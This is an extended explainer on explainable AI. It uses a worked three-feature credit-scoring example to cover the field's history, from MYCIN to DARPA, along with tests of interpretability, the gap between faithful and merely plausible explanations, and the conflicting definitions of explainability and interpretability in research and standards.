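# Explainable AI: what explainability means, how it differs from interpretability, and how it is used to check legal compliance

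## How a model reaches a decision and who asks for an explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is the effort to give people true and understandable accounts of how AI models work and why they produce particular outputs. Lenders, hospitals, employers and armies use such models to score applications, read scans and flag events for a person to review. Not even the engineers who built many of these models can say in ordinary terms why a given input led to a given output. Work on the problem goes back to medical advice programs of the 1970s. It now involves computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers, who have not agreed on terms. Some treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, while others distinguish between them.

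A model is a program that turns inputs into an output such as a score, a label or a passage of text. Most models today are fitted, which means a computer adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match past data reasonably well. It is easier to see what there is to explain when a model is small enough to calculate by hand.

### A credit model with three inputs

Suppose a lender scores every loan application with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 350:

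Score = 300 + 4 × income − 3 × credit utilisation + 10 × years of credit history

Income is annual income in thousands. Credit utilisation, which lenders express as a percentage, is the amount of credit a person is using compared with the amount available (Equifax, *What is Credit Utilization?*). For example, a $300 balance on a card with a $1,000 limit is a utilisation of 30% (Chase, *How credit utilization affects your credit score*).

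The three inputs are the model's features. The number that multiplies a feature is its weight, and the 300 is a constant that every applicant starts with. The 350 is the threshold that turns a score into a decision.

An applicant with an income of 30, a utilisation of 60 and four years of credit history scores 300 + (4 × 30) − (3 × 60) + (10 × 4) = 300 + 120 − 180 + 40 = 280. That is 70 points short of the 350 needed, so the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant at this lender has an income of 40, a utilisation of 40 and six years of history, and is approved with a score of 400, 50 points more than needed.

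| | Weight | Applicant | Points | Average applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | 300 | | 300 |
| Income (thousands) | +4 | 30 | +120 | 40 | +160 |
| Credit utilisation (%) | −3 | 60 | −180 | 40 | −120 |
| Years of credit history | +10 | 4 | +40 | 6 | +60 |
| **Score** | | | **280** | | **400** |

Even here, the weights can be misread, because the size of a weight depends on the unit of its feature. Credit history has the largest weight but moves the applicant's score by only 40 points, while utilisation has the smallest weight and moves it by 180. If the lender measured credit history in months instead of years, its weight would fall from 10 to about 0.83 and every score would stay the same.

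The threshold is separate from the formula. Someone at the lender chose 350, presumably based on how many bad loans the business can absorb. A lender willing to take more risk might choose 275 and approve the same applicant with 280 points. A full answer to "why did you refuse me?" therefore has to explain both the score of 280 and the threshold of 350, and the weights help explain only the score.

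Real credit scores are more complicated. In this model, each extra percentage point of utilisation lowers the score by three points, whether utilisation rises from 5% to 6% or from 60% to 61%. According to Experian's *What Is a Credit Utilization Rate?*, the harm to a real score becomes more pronounced at about 30%, and a utilisation of 0% is worse than 1% because the scoring model then has too little information. Chase adds that scoring models may include the utilisation of each card as well as the total. A formula that included these effects would be longer, but a patient person could still follow it.

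### From a points table to a neural network

The credit formula is in effect a points table. The lender's staff could have agreed on the points, or a computer could have used the records of past borrowers to adjust the weights until the scores separated those who repaid from those who did not as well as possible. In the second case, the weight of −3 is the number that fitted the records, and nobody chose it for a reason. A person can still read it and say exactly what it does to any applicant's score.

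Neural networks repeat this arithmetic many times. One unit of a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A row of units makes a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. If the credit network has ten units in its first layer, income has ten weights instead of one, and each leads to the score through further weights. Whether a higher income raises the score, and by how much, may then depend on the applicant's utilisation and history, so no single weight gives the effect of income as the +4 did. Weights in the middle of the network multiply unnamed mixtures that the fitting happened to produce from inputs such as income and utilisation.

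Size is another obstacle. Kimi K3, a language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion fitted numbers, or parameters, and was the largest model with downloadable weights when *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) was revised that summer. Each step of its computation uses about 104 billion of them. A person reading one parameter per second, without sleeping, would need roughly 89,000 years to read them all, compared with a few seconds for the four numbers in the credit formula. Reading them wouldn't help much anyway, because the individual numbers have no separate meanings.

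### Why people cannot follow some models

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose workings a person cannot follow. In a 2016 paper, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity that people often confuse: secrecy, lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of the model itself.

The credit formula has three weights and needs only simple arithmetic, but if the lender keeps the weights secret, a refused applicant learns nothing beyond the refusal. Lenders have reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy the formula, and applicants who knew it could temporarily improve their scores, for example by paying down a card the week before applying and running the balance up again the week after. If the lender published the formula as computer code, an applicant who can't read code would be no better off, although a friend who can could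 explain it in a minute. This is Burrell's second cause, and the remedy is education or a competent intermediary.

Neither disclosure nor training removes the third kind of opacity. Moonshot AI put K3's full weights online in July 2026, with a detailed technical report, under a licence that lets others download and modify the model, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Plenty of people have the training to run the model, but they still cannot trace in their heads how it arrives at a sentence. Burrell illustrated the same problem with a far smaller network that recognises handwritten digits. The network did not split the job into steps a person would recognise, such as looking for a loop or a horizontal bar.

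What one should ask for depends on the cause. A rule that forces companies to publish their models works well against secrecy but does almost nothing about scale. Most of the technical work in explainable AI tries to address the third cause, and it can succeed completely without helping an applicant whose lender refuses to explain its decision.

### From MYCIN to DARPA

The first programs with built-in explanations were relatively easy to explain because people had written their rules. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections using rules that its builders had collected from medical experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes the rule that if an organism is a Gram-negative coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a certainty of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. When the program displayed a question,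 the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. If the question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the program then displayed its current goal (working out the organism's category), the facts already established, and the rule that needed the missing fact. The doctor could also type HOW and the number of a fact to see the rules behind it. If the doctor had entered that fact earlier, the program replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

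MYCIN could explain its advice because of two design choices. It kept a tree of its goals, recording every rule it had tried under each goal and why any rule had failed. Its builders also composed all the rules from a library of 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence automatically. The explanations therefore came directly from the rules and the log that had produced the advice, without anyone having to guess afterwards what the program had done.

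The term "explainable AI" came later, from an army training game. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, describe Full Spectrum Command, in which a trainee captain commands about 120 computer-controlled soldiers. They cite MYCIN as one of the systems they drew on. After a mission, the trainee could replay it, click on a soldier and pick from a fixed menu of questions, such as what the platoon's mission was or how much ammunition it had left. The program answered by filling in sentence templates from its mission log. One purpose of the explanations was to stop trainees from blaming the software for the results of their own orders.

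Van Lent and colleagues report that early versions of the system also explained what the smaller units were doing. The developers removed these explanations, partly because they exposed behaviour that did not match US Army doctrine. They also report that the system could not explain why a platoon should secure the perimeter before it assaults the building, because the program had the order of the steps but not the reason for it. The credit formula has the same gap. It can be used to show an applicant that high utilisation took 180 points off the score, but not whether high utilisation is a good ground for refusing a loan. An account of how a decision came about is therefore different from a justification, which gives reasons why the decision is right under some rule or standard.

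Rule-based programs then became less common as fitted models spread. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that started the US military research agency's programme in the field, attributes this to the older systems' cost and their brittleness in the real world. It describes the newer models as more effective but less explainable, and the problem as partly "the result of AI's success". The programme ran from May 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha's review of its first phase, lists eleven teams that built explainable systems and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation. The programme included psychologists because, in Gunning and Aha's judgement, the older systems had not met users' needs even when the trace was available. A summary of a system's inner workings, in their view, is not enough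 to make someone understand it.

### Who wants to know, and what for

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes the user as an expert in the subject but not in machine learning. Gunning and Aha's examples are an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue and an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle. Such people want to know why the system did one thing rather than another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. At the lender, this user is the loan officer who can overrule the score. If the applicant moved from abroad four years ago and the credit file starts on the day of arrival, an officer who can see that credit history contributed only 40 points has a reason to review the score.

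The DARPA programme was not designed for people in the refused applicant's position. An affected person, meaning the person a decision is about, usually has no expertise in lending and no access to the system, and has much more at stake in the single case. The applicant may want to know whether the lender used correct data. Suppose the lender calculated the 60% utilisation from a $600 debt and a $1,000 card limit, but the bank had already raised the limit to $2,000. The true utilisation is then 30%, the score is 300 + 120 − 90 + 40 = 370, and the lender should have approved the loan. The applicant can discover this only by learning which figure the lender used. Other applicants will accept the figures and want to know what to change before they apply again, or whether they have grounds to contest the refusal. In some cases the law obliges the lender to answer them.

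Developers examine the same model across all applications, mostly to find mistakes. Suppose a new data supplier reports utilisation as a fraction, 0.6 instead of 60. The deduction shrinks from 180 points to 1.8, the applicant scores 458.2, and the lender approves a loan it meant to refuse. Nobody complains, because people rarely contest an approval. A developer who checks the points for each feature will spot the error at once, but may take a while to notice it from the final scores alone.

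An auditor checks a system against stated requirements and may work for the operator, an outside firm or a public authority. Auditors are more concerned with patterns across groups than with single cases. The credit formula does not include age, but a 22-year-old who first borrowed at 18 has at most four years of credit history and so can earn at most 40 points from that feature. To investigate whether this puts young applicants at an unlawful disadvantage, an auditor needs data on who applies and either the formula or at least the freedom to run many test cases through it.

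Courts usually get involved last, after two parties already disagree. A judge has to establish what the lender did on a particular day and whether it was entitled to do it. Establishing what the lender did may require a record of the model version and the inputs it used, and the calculation that produced 280 is good evidence. To decide whether the lender was entitled to do it, the judge needs the lender's reasons for counting utilisation at all, for counting it at three points per percentage point, and for setting the cutoff at 350.

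## What it takes to explain a model's inner workings in human terms

A loan officer, an applicant, a developer, an auditor and a judge could all ask a lender to explain its model in human terms, and each would need a different answer. Their requests differ in what the lender should explain, to whom, in what vocabulary, and how well, so the claim that a model "can be explained" means little unless it specifies all four.

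### Four questions behind one phrase

An explanation may cover the whole mechanism, a single output, or the training that produced the model. For the credit model, the formula explains the mechanism, and the sum that comes to 280 explains the output. Neither explains why utilisation has a weight of −3. If a computer fitted that weight, explaining it requires the records of past borrowers and the fitting procedure. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, count the fitting procedure as part of the model.

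An explanation can use inputs ("utilisation lowered the score by 180 points"), rules ("we refuse anyone who scores below 350"), or patterns inside the model. Suppose one unit in a neural network for the same lender computes 2 × income − 5 × utilisation and replaces negative results with zero. That description is exact, but a loan officer has no concept that matches it. Someone could name the unit "room to repay", but that name is a guess that needs testing. Gambhir and colleagues see the same problem in physics, where a researcher can inspect what one layer of an image network responds to and still struggle to connect it with any physical quantity.

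In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher calls a model interpretable for a particular stakeholder if that stakeholder can understand it well enough. The same model can therefore be interpretable for its developer and opaque to an applicant. Legal explanations usually need to suit only a typical reader. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, point out that such explanations may address the "average" customer rather than each individual.

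The last question is the hardest to settle because understanding comes in degrees. In Fleisher's example, a climate scientist understands better than a layperson why wildfires have become more frequent, but a layperson who hears a short account of temperature and drought still gains some understanding. Nobody has established how much understanding of an AI system is enough. Speith et al. describe the lack of clarity about what it means to understand such a system as a roadblock for the whole field.

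### Three tests and five hard cases

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three things they might mean:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time.
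- **Decomposability:** each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the learning procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

The credit formula passes the first two easily, and whether it passes the third depends on how the lender obtained the weights. There is no standard way to measure any of this. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) counted people's correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. An earlier study it cites measured how far people's estimates were from the true output.

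Harder cases pull the tests apart. The times below are rough estimates for one person with a pencil.

| Model | Can a person run it by hand? | Does each part have a meaning? | Do people understand the learning procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with five leaves | Yes, in seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Linear model with 10,000 features | No, about 28 hours | Only if the features do | Yes |
| 1,000 five-leaf trees voting | Barely, about two hours | Each tree does, the total hardly | Yes, in outline |
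| Lookup table with a million rows | One case yes, the whole no | Each row does | Yes |
| Large neural network with public weights | No | Mostly not | Only in part |

A five-leaf tree for the lender might first check the applicant's utilisation. If it is above 50%, the tree approves the loan only if income is above 60. If it is 50% or below, the tree approves anyone with at least two years of credit history, and approves the others only if income is above 50. The tree refuses the applicant from the running example after two checks. Trees are this easy to follow only when they are small, so *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its trees.

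The linear model has the same form as the credit formula, but with 10,000 features, calculating its output by hand would take about 28 hours at ten seconds for each multiplication and addition. Its weights can also mislead someone who reads them one at a time. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those features, the weight on vaccination also reflects the fact that vulnerable people get vaccinated more often. The learning procedure is the strong point of linear models, because mathematicians can prove that it converges to one solution when there are enough records. With fewer records than features, many sets of weights may fit equally well.

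With 1,000 trees, a clerk would need 2,000 to 3,000 simple checks per applicant. Suppose 540 trees vote to refuse and 460 to approve. Each vote has a clear reason, but explaining the refusal could mean giving up to 540 of them. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that the difficulty is partly mathematical. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can quickly explain every such ensemble as the number of members grows, even if each member has a small fixed size. Ensembles of only a few trees can be explained quickly, but the same is not true of all combinations of a few linear models, even though a single linear model is easy to read. These are worst-case results, so a particular ensemble may still be easy to explain.

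The lookup table is the strangest case because it does fairly well on the tests but explains almost nothing. With income from 0 to 200, utilisation from 0 to 100 and history from 0 to 50, all in whole numbers, it needs 201 × 101 × 51 = 1,035,351 rows. A clerk can find the right row in seconds, and it contains the word "refuse" next to 30, 60 and 4. If the lender filled in the table by copying decisions, the learning procedure is also easy to understand. Even if the lender had generated every row from the credit formula, no single row would show the formula.

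Publishing the weights of a large neural network such as Kimi K3 does little to explain it, because a single step of the computation would take about 3,300 years at one multiplication per second. Researchers who study "circuits", groups of units that together carry out a recognisable step, look for meaning in parts larger than a single number. Lipton wrote that the methods for training neural networks plainly work, but that nobody understood how or could guarantee success on a new problem. Lipton also thinks a compact network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree, since size matters more than type in this comparison, and adds that human beings fail all three tests of transparency.

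Lipton's third test, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. The later *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* use the term for the procedure that leads from input to output, which can cause confusion. A network with public weights arguably passes the newer version of the test, since anyone can inspect the arithmetic.

### What philosophers and psychologists count as an explanation

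The lookup table suggests that access to a mechanism is not enough for an explanation. Philosophers have argued for decades about what else an explanation requires, and Sovrano and colleagues count at least five definitions of explanation in the literature.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that to explain an event is to derive it logically from general laws and the facts of the case. In the credit model, the formula and the threshold are the laws, the figures 30, 60 and 4 are the facts, and the refusal follows from them. But a neural network's output also follows from its weights and its input, and deriving it that way does not make it easier to understand. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, reports that most researchers have given up the deductive account as a theory of everyday explanation.

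Causal accounts require an explanation to give information about what caused the event. In the interventionist version that Fleisher uses, X is a cause of Y if changing X, and nothing else that could affect Y, changes Y. Cutting the applicant's utilisation from 60 to 30 raises the score from 280 to 370 and turns the refusal into an approval. An extra year of credit history raises the score only to 290, so the refusal stands. Both features are causes of the score, but only the first change affects the decision. Even a complete list of causes can be useless to the person who receives it. Miller argues that someone who extracts a chain of causes and displays it leaves the reader to work out the explanation.

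A contrast usually narrows the list of causes an explanation needs to include. People who ask why something happened mean why it happened rather than something else. Miller calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil. To explain why a program labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", it is enough to say that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes or wings.

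The applicant's refusal has a different explanation for each foil:

- Why did the lender refuse this applicant and approve the average one? Their scores are 120 points apart. Utilisation accounts for 60 of these points, income for 40 and credit history for 20.
- Why did the lender refuse this applicant now, after approving the same person last year? Suppose last year's figures were an income of 30, a utilisation of 30 and three years of history, for a score of 360. Income has not changed and history has improved by 10 points, so the whole answer is utilisation, which costs 90 points more than it did.

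Both answers are true, but either would be of little use to an applicant who wanted the other. People often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind, so a program that explains decisions has to ask for it or guess.

On a fourth account, an explanation is whatever gives its audience understanding. Fleisher adds that the audience must be able to use what they have learned. For example, an applicant who understands the refusal can work out that paying the card down to 30% will help more than waiting a year. Sovrano and colleagues use a related definition, in which an explanation is an answer to a stated or unstated question that helps someone understand. They prefer it because it fits legal practice and does not limit explanations to causes.

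Miller draws four findings from research on how people explain things to each other. Explanations are contrastive, as discussed above. They are also selective, in that people pick one or two causes from many, with predictable biases. Causes satisfy people better than probabilities do, so "most applicants like you default" is a poor explanation unless it comes with a reason why they default. Explaining is also social, because a good explainer adjusts to what the listener seems to know. Some of the evidence is quite direct, such as an experiment Miller describes by Gerstenberg and colleagues. People watched two balls collide and judged what would have happened without the collision, and eye-tracking showed them following the path the ball would have taken.

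Most of this research is about how people explain everyday events to each other, and how far it applies to software is partly a guess. It also creates a temptation to choose a less likely but more convincing explanation over the true cause because, as Miller notes, it might work better if the aim is to win a user's trust.

### Convincing explanations and true ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output.

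Suppose the lender's letter blames the refusal on missed payments. Most readers would find this plausible, since lenders care about missed payments, but it is completely unfaithful because the credit formula doesn't use them. A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. On real credit scores, a utilisation of 0% can be worse than 1%, so a lender could truthfully tell someone that their score fell because they had stopped borrowing, and they might well think this was a mistake.

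A program can produce convincing explanations that don't reflect how a model reached its prediction, even if nobody intends to deceive. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate text generator learns from explanations people have written. The generator learns to write what people find reasonable, but nothing in its training ties the text to the model's calculation. They worry most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but unfaithful reason for it.

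Asking users whether an explanation helped them does not show whether it is faithful, because a false explanation can also help. In a thought experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that is supposed to highlight the words behind each of a model's answers. Instead, it highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents how the model reached its answer. People also cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because if they already knew how the model worked, they wouldn't need one.

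Comparing outputs is a better check, but two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. Rudin (2018) gives an example from criminal justice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because both features are correlated with race in the data, a second model built to explain the first could match its predictions fairly well with the rule that it flags people because they are black. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica made the mistake of concluding that COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US bail and parole decisions, depended on race because a model ProPublica had fitted to it did. Similarly, the lookup table can agree with the credit formula on every applicant, even though one involves finding a row and the other adding up points.

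Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which are useful only if an explanation can fail them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites methods whose explanations stayed the same after researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, so the explanations could not have been about the model. Different tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem because test results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree because they doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful method.

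### Whether a short explanation has to be partly false

That doubt rests on an argument that threatens much of explainable AI. Rudin puts it bluntly: "Explanations must be wrong." Fleisher, who disagrees, reconstructs the case against explaining an opaque model with a simpler one:

1. The simpler model does not compute the same function as the original.
2. It represents the original imperfectly, so the two sometimes give different outputs.
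3. An explanation with both of these defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore such explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Rudin supports the second premise by arguing that a simple model that always agreed with the original could replace it. In practice, the two disagree on some cases. If they agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a reader can't tell which ones.

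*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that an explanation simpler than the model must give a different output from the model on at least one input. The paper measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Each function has only one such length, so an explanation with a shorter length than the model's must be a different function.

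The proof is sound, but its scope is limited. The credit formula reproduces all million rows of the lookup table, so in this case a short explanation is entirely true. The theorem depends on the complexity of the function, not the length of its written form. For a large neural network, nobody knows how short an exact description could be, since no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem also guarantees a difference on only one input, which may never come up. Rao shows that explanations of a limited region, such as applicants similar to a given applicant, can be much simpler and still accurate there.

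Some explanations state a single fact about a model instead of approximating the whole model. An example is "With a utilisation of 30% we would have approved the loan." If someone has confirmed this by running the model on that case, the statement is true, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model. The argument therefore applies to simplified models but not to single facts that someone has checked, though these tell the applicant much less.

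Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientists often explain things with false models. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. Their interactions hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature, and students who learn the law understand gases better. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food. Such deliberate falsehoods, or idealisations, make a model simple enough to use, show which factors make no difference, and hide some real causes so that others stand out. Fleisher thinks a small linear formula fitted to a neural network's behaviour around one loan application can do the same. Fleisher concedes that current methods often give conflicting answers about which features mattered, and that successful uses may be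 rare for now.

This answers the claim that simplified explanations can never work, but it doesn't show that any particular one does. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computation, its builders assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and they later dropped the assumption. The gas law also contains a falsehood, but it concerns something that makes almost no difference to the result.

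One of Sullivan's proposed tests checks for this by removing the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant and seeing whether the decision stays the same. For the credit model, removing a feature can mean replacing its value with the average applicant's. If the explanation is "your utilisation was too high", income becomes 40, history becomes 6, and the score is 340. The lender would still refuse, so the explanation passes. If the explanation is "your income was too low", utilisation becomes 40, history becomes 6, and the score is 360. The lender would approve, so the explanation fails, even if it looks reasonable in a letter.

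Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this test to the leading methods, and doubted that they would pass reliably, given their known weaknesses. The audience also matters, because physicists know that the gas law breaks down at high pressure, but an applicant can't tell where a three-line summary of a neural network stops being true.

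## How explainability is distinguished from interpretability

Researchers, standards bodies and software companies disagree about whether "interpretability" and "explainability" mean different things. Those who distinguish them do so in different ways, and some definitions reverse the meanings of the two words. Calling a model "explainable but not interpretable" can therefore make sense under one definition and be nearly contradictory under another.

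### Synonyms, or two kinds of model

The simplest usage treats "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. Graziani and co-authors, for example, begin a taxonomy of the field by describing interpretability for AI as "also referred to as eXplainable AI". ITI, a trade association of technology companies, notes that people often use the terms interchangeably and chooses "explainability" because an international standard defines it (ITI 2022).

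Other authors tie each word to a kind of model. Rudin calls a model interpretable if people can follow it directly, and uses "explainable" only for an opaque model paired with a second, post-hoc model that explains it. An article about Rudin's paper in The Next Web (2020) gives decision trees and linear regression as examples of interpretable AI. It calls the difference between interpretable and explainable AI fundamental but says most mainstream outlets ignore it. The credit formula is interpretable in Rudin's sense. If the lender replaced it with a neural network and then fitted a points table to the network's decisions, the network would be explainable at best.

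Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, complains that this usage has split the literature. Some researchers develop explanation techniques for complex black boxes, while others build interpretable models and ignore those techniques. Leblanc disputes the underlying assumption that interpretability and explainability are substitutes.

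Post-hoc explanations can be useful even for readable models. *Classifying XAI Methods to Resolve Conceptual Ambiguity* (2025) describes an experiment on breast cancer data in which the researchers applied LIME, a method that fits a small model around a single prediction, even to models they already considered interpretable. The lender could explain its readable model without special software by telling an applicant, "Utilisation accounts for 60 of the 120 points between you and our average applicant." Most applicants would get more from this post-hoc explanation than from the formula.

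### Mechanics, causes and meanings

Some business writing draws the distinction differently. Gall (2018), in *Machine Learning Explainability vs Interpretability*, defines interpretability as how far people can observe "cause and effect" in a system, or how well they can predict the effect of changing an input. Explainability is how far people can explain a system's "internal mechanics" in "human terms". The article appeared on the data science website KDnuggets in December 2018, when Gall was an editor at the technical publisher Packt. Packt's textbook *Understanding the difference between interpretability and explainability* also defines interpretability by cause and effect, and warns that many academics swap its definitions of the two terms. Gall may not have been the first to make this distinction.

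Someone who knows that ten more percentage points of utilisation lower the credit score by 30 points has what Gall calls interpretability. It is less clear what explainability would add. Gall compares it to a school science experiment, in which pupils can see what they are doing but can explain it only once they know the chemistry. In the credit model, the equivalent of the chemistry would be the reason people with high utilisation default more often, if they do. That is knowledge about borrowers, not the model's internal mechanics, so the example does not fit Gall's definition of explainability.

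Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability as the ability to map that interpretation onto existing knowledge in the relevant field. They point out that Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant were exactly 1. Similarly, a credit-scoring formula with a weight of −3 on utilisation, the share of a credit limit in use, would be just as interpretable if the weight were +3, but a credit analyst would struggle to explain why the lender rewards people for using more of their limit.

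A model can easily be interpretable without being explainable. Gambhir and colleagues think the reverse generally does not happen, because someone has to identify a behaviour before they can connect it to anything. A partial interpretation may be enough to explain a result. For example, some predictions in particle physics involve nearly impossible integrals, but physicists can still identify how the result scales and relate that to the underlying theory.

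The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws the boundary differently again. Its *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary 2023 framework for managing AI risks, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". In the refused applicant's case, the formula and the threshold belong to explainability, while interpretability includes the fact that a score of 280 means the lender considers the loan too risky.

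According to NIST, explainability can answer "how" a system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why". NIST suggests addressing poor interpretability by describing why the system made a particular prediction, which most other sources would call giving an explanation. ITI, following the international standard, instead associates "why" with explainability.

As a result, some sources use "explainability" for understanding a model's inner workings, while others use "interpretability". Companies that sell software for overseeing AI also disagree. Holistic AI defines explainability in almost the same words as Gall, while Credo AI describes interpretability as "understanding a model's internal mechanics". XAI Tutorials' *Terminology*, a page from an online course, describes interpretability the same way as Credo AI and adds that it usually implies a "glass-box" model.

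| Source | Word for the inner workings | What the other word covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gall | Explainability | Observing cause and effect |
| NIST | Explainability | The meaning of an output in context |
| Holistic AI | Explainability | – |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Interpretability | The link to expert knowledge |
| Credo AI | Interpretability | Understandable justifications for outputs |
| XAI Tutorials | Interpretability | A black box's behaviour in human terms |

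If a lender writes "the model must be explainable" into a contract, one supplier could provide a diagram of the network and another a template for refusal letters, and both could cite a published definition of explainability.

### Definitions that start from the audience

Some definitions distinguish the two terms mainly by who understands the system. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the UK's academy of sciences, uses "interpretable" for "some sense of understanding how the technology works". "Explainable" implies that more kinds of users can understand how or why the system reached a conclusion. On this view, a lending model that only its engineers understand is interpretable, and it becomes explainable when loan officers and applicants can understand its conclusions too. The briefing also lists "justifiable", meaning that people can understand the case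 for an outcome, and "contestable", meaning that users have the information they need to argue against it. It acknowledges that people use all these terms inconsistently.

*Classifying XAI Methods to Resolve Conceptual Ambiguity* reports a similar split in the research literature, between plain language for non-experts and specialised language for technical users. It also reports a distinction by object, in which explainability concerns a single prediction and interpretability concerns the whole model. The article adopts Dib's formal version of this second distinction. A model has local explainability if, for every input and output, there is an explanation that makes the decision intelligible to users. It has global interpretability if users can grasp the whole function from inputs to outputs without needing an explanation for each case. For the credit model, the sum that comes to 280 provides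 local explainability, and the formula provides global interpretability. Other authors call these two properties local and global explainability.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) treats the audience as central and calls for methods that focus on human understanding rather than just transferring knowledge. For example, if a lender sent its formula to every applicant, it would transfer knowledge, but some applicants would understand no more than before.

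The international standards organisations ISO and IEC have published two definitions of explainability. Under ISO/IEC 22989, their 2022 standard on AI terminology, a system is explainable if it can express the "important factors" behind its results in terms that people can understand. *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article from the telecoms company Orange, repeats this definition. The technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) instead defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

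A letter that lists utilisation, income and credit history in order of importance would probably meet the 2022 definition. Under the 2025 definition, it matters who receives the letter and whether it lets them understand the reasons. The 2025 definition also has a wider scope. The March 2025 draft of TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) counts statistical patterns across all of a system's decisions as behaviour, so explainability would cover an auditor's question about how the lender treats young applicants as well as the applicant's question about a single refusal.

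ISO/IEC admit that the field has "a certain terminological inconsistency". They use "explainability" as an umbrella term to help companies meet legal requirements "labelled one way or another". The March draft reserves the narrower term "intrinsic interpretability" for models whose criteria and decision process can be understood from their own structure or content. Access to the structure is not enough, and a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify, according to the draft.

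The draft also distinguishes two meanings of "black box". An opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability, while a closed box lets outsiders see only its outputs. The credit formula on a secret server is closed, even though it is intrinsically interpretable. Kimi K3 is opaque but not closed, because anyone can download its weights.

The draft's definition of an explanation is permissive, because it covers either a rationale or a justification, expressed in a way that humans can understand. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it played any part. Suppose the lender's written policy allows it to refuse anyone with a utilisation above 50%, but its neural network refused the applicant mainly because of income. A letter citing the policy would count as an explanation under the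 draft, even though it does not describe how the network reached its output.

NIST's earlier work on the subject deals with this problem directly. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose these requirements for a system that is supposed to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
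- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand the explanations.
- Explanation Accuracy: an explanation correctly reflects why the system generated the output, or how the system works.
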